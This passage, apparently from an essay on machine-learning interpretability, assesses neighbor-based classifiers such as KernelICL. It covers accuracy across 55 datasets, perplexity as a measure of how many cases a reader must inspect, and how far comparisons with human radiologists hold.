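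| 2 | Geometric | as in Level 1, with weights from comparing embeddings that one encoder produces for both inputs |
| 3 | Distance-based | as in Level 2, with weights that depend only on the distance between the embeddings |

At Level 3, with the labels coded as 0 and 1, the prediction is

$$\hat{y}(x) = \frac{\sum_i F\big(\lVert h(x) - h(x_i)\rVert\big)\, y_i}{\sum_j F\big(\lVert h(x) - h(x_j)\rVert\big)},$$

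where $h$ is the encoder and $F$ gives less weight to more distant cases.

Miftachov and colleagues used this scale to design KernelICL. It starts from TabICL, a foundation model for data tables, and replaces the last part of the network with a weighted average of training labels. On 55 datasets, the three versions of KernelICL averaged between 82.79% and 82.88% accuracy. A version with a conventional final network and the same extra training averaged 82.91%, so making the last step readable barely reduced average accuracy.

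They also measure how many cases a reader would have to inspect, using the perplexity of the weights:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(w) = \exp\Big(-\sum_i w_i \log w_i\Big).$$

Four cases with equal weights have a perplexity of 4. If one case has a weight of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, the perplexity is about 2.6. A model at Level 3, the top level, can still be impractical to check by hand. The Gaussian version of KernelICL is at that level, and its perplexity averaged 28.6% of the number of training cases, which would be about 286 cases in a training set of 1,000. A version with five neighbors was much easier to inspect, but its accuracy was 81.28%.

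Level 3, the top level, also leaves the embedding unexplained. It includes both neighbor voting on the original columns of a table and neighbor voting on KernelICL's learned embeddings. Miftachov and colleagues separate these two with a second scale, which rates how much a method adapts to each dataset. But a frozen image encoder doesn't adapt to each dataset, just as raw columns don't. By their definitions, a five-neighbor vote on DINOv3 embeddings would therefore get the same two ratings as a five-neighbor vote on age and blood pressure.

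A nearest-neighbor vote would reach Level 3 even if its embeddings merely encoded the answers of a Level 0 black-box classifier, because the vote depends only on distances. Miftachov and colleagues acknowledge that a simple weighting formula concentrates the complexity in the embedding. Their levels measure how openly a model combines the stored labels, which is useful to know, but not whether anyone understands what the model treats as similar.

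Their test on diabetes records addresses that question more directly. For each of 154 patients, they measured how far the five neighbors were from the patient on each original feature, relative to the average across all features. With ordinary neighbor voting, this relative distance was 1.21 for blood glucose and 0.71 for skin thickness. With KernelICL, it fell to 0.59 for glucose and rose to 1.18 for skin thickness, so the learned metric chose neighbors closer to the patient in glucose and further away in skin thickness. Glucose is a major risk factor for diabetes, and accuracy rose from 68.8% to 75.3%.

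This gives a doctor some idea of which features weigh heavily in the metric. But it is an average over many patients, so it doesn't explain why the model chose a particular neighbor. It also requires data with named columns, which photographs lack.

### The comparison with human experts

Defenders often liken these classifiers to experts. Chen and colleagues mention radiologists who compare a suspected tumor with typical tumor images. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, neighbor voting resembles the way people decide from experience, which is one reason it is popular where interpretability matters. A radiologist may not be able to say exactly why two scans look alike, so it can seem unfair to expect more from a network.

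Lipton notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that people have none of his three kinds of transparency. They may also use one process to decide and another to explain the decision. If so, an expert's explanation is more like a post hoc explanation than a record of how the expert decided. This is awkward for Rudin, who rejects post hoc explanations but bases her standard for images on how people explain themselves.

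The network's explanation is better than the expert's in one respect, because a retrieval classifier used the cases it displays, while a radiologist may think of a similar case only after reaching a diagnosis. People can also give misleading reasons. Lipton mentions college admissions decisions that were credited to "leadership" or "originality", labels that often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

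In other respects, the expert offers more. A colleague can ask the radiologist which feature made two scans look alike, and whether they would still look alike without it. The answer may be wrong, but the colleague can test it on other scans. The radiologist and the colleague also share a sense of similarity. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that people can't assume they share one with an encoder. Users can't ask a row of neighbors follow-up questions, although they can answer some of them by editing the picture and repeating the search.

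If an encoder needed no explanation because people can't explain their own sense of similarity, an ordinary deep classifier would need none either, and showing the neighbors would make no difference. At most, the comparison with people suggests that they can sometimes rely on a system they don't fully understand. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin and her coauthors say interpretability is probably unnecessary when a person can check or correct the result afterward, as when software outlines the chambers of the heart on a scan.
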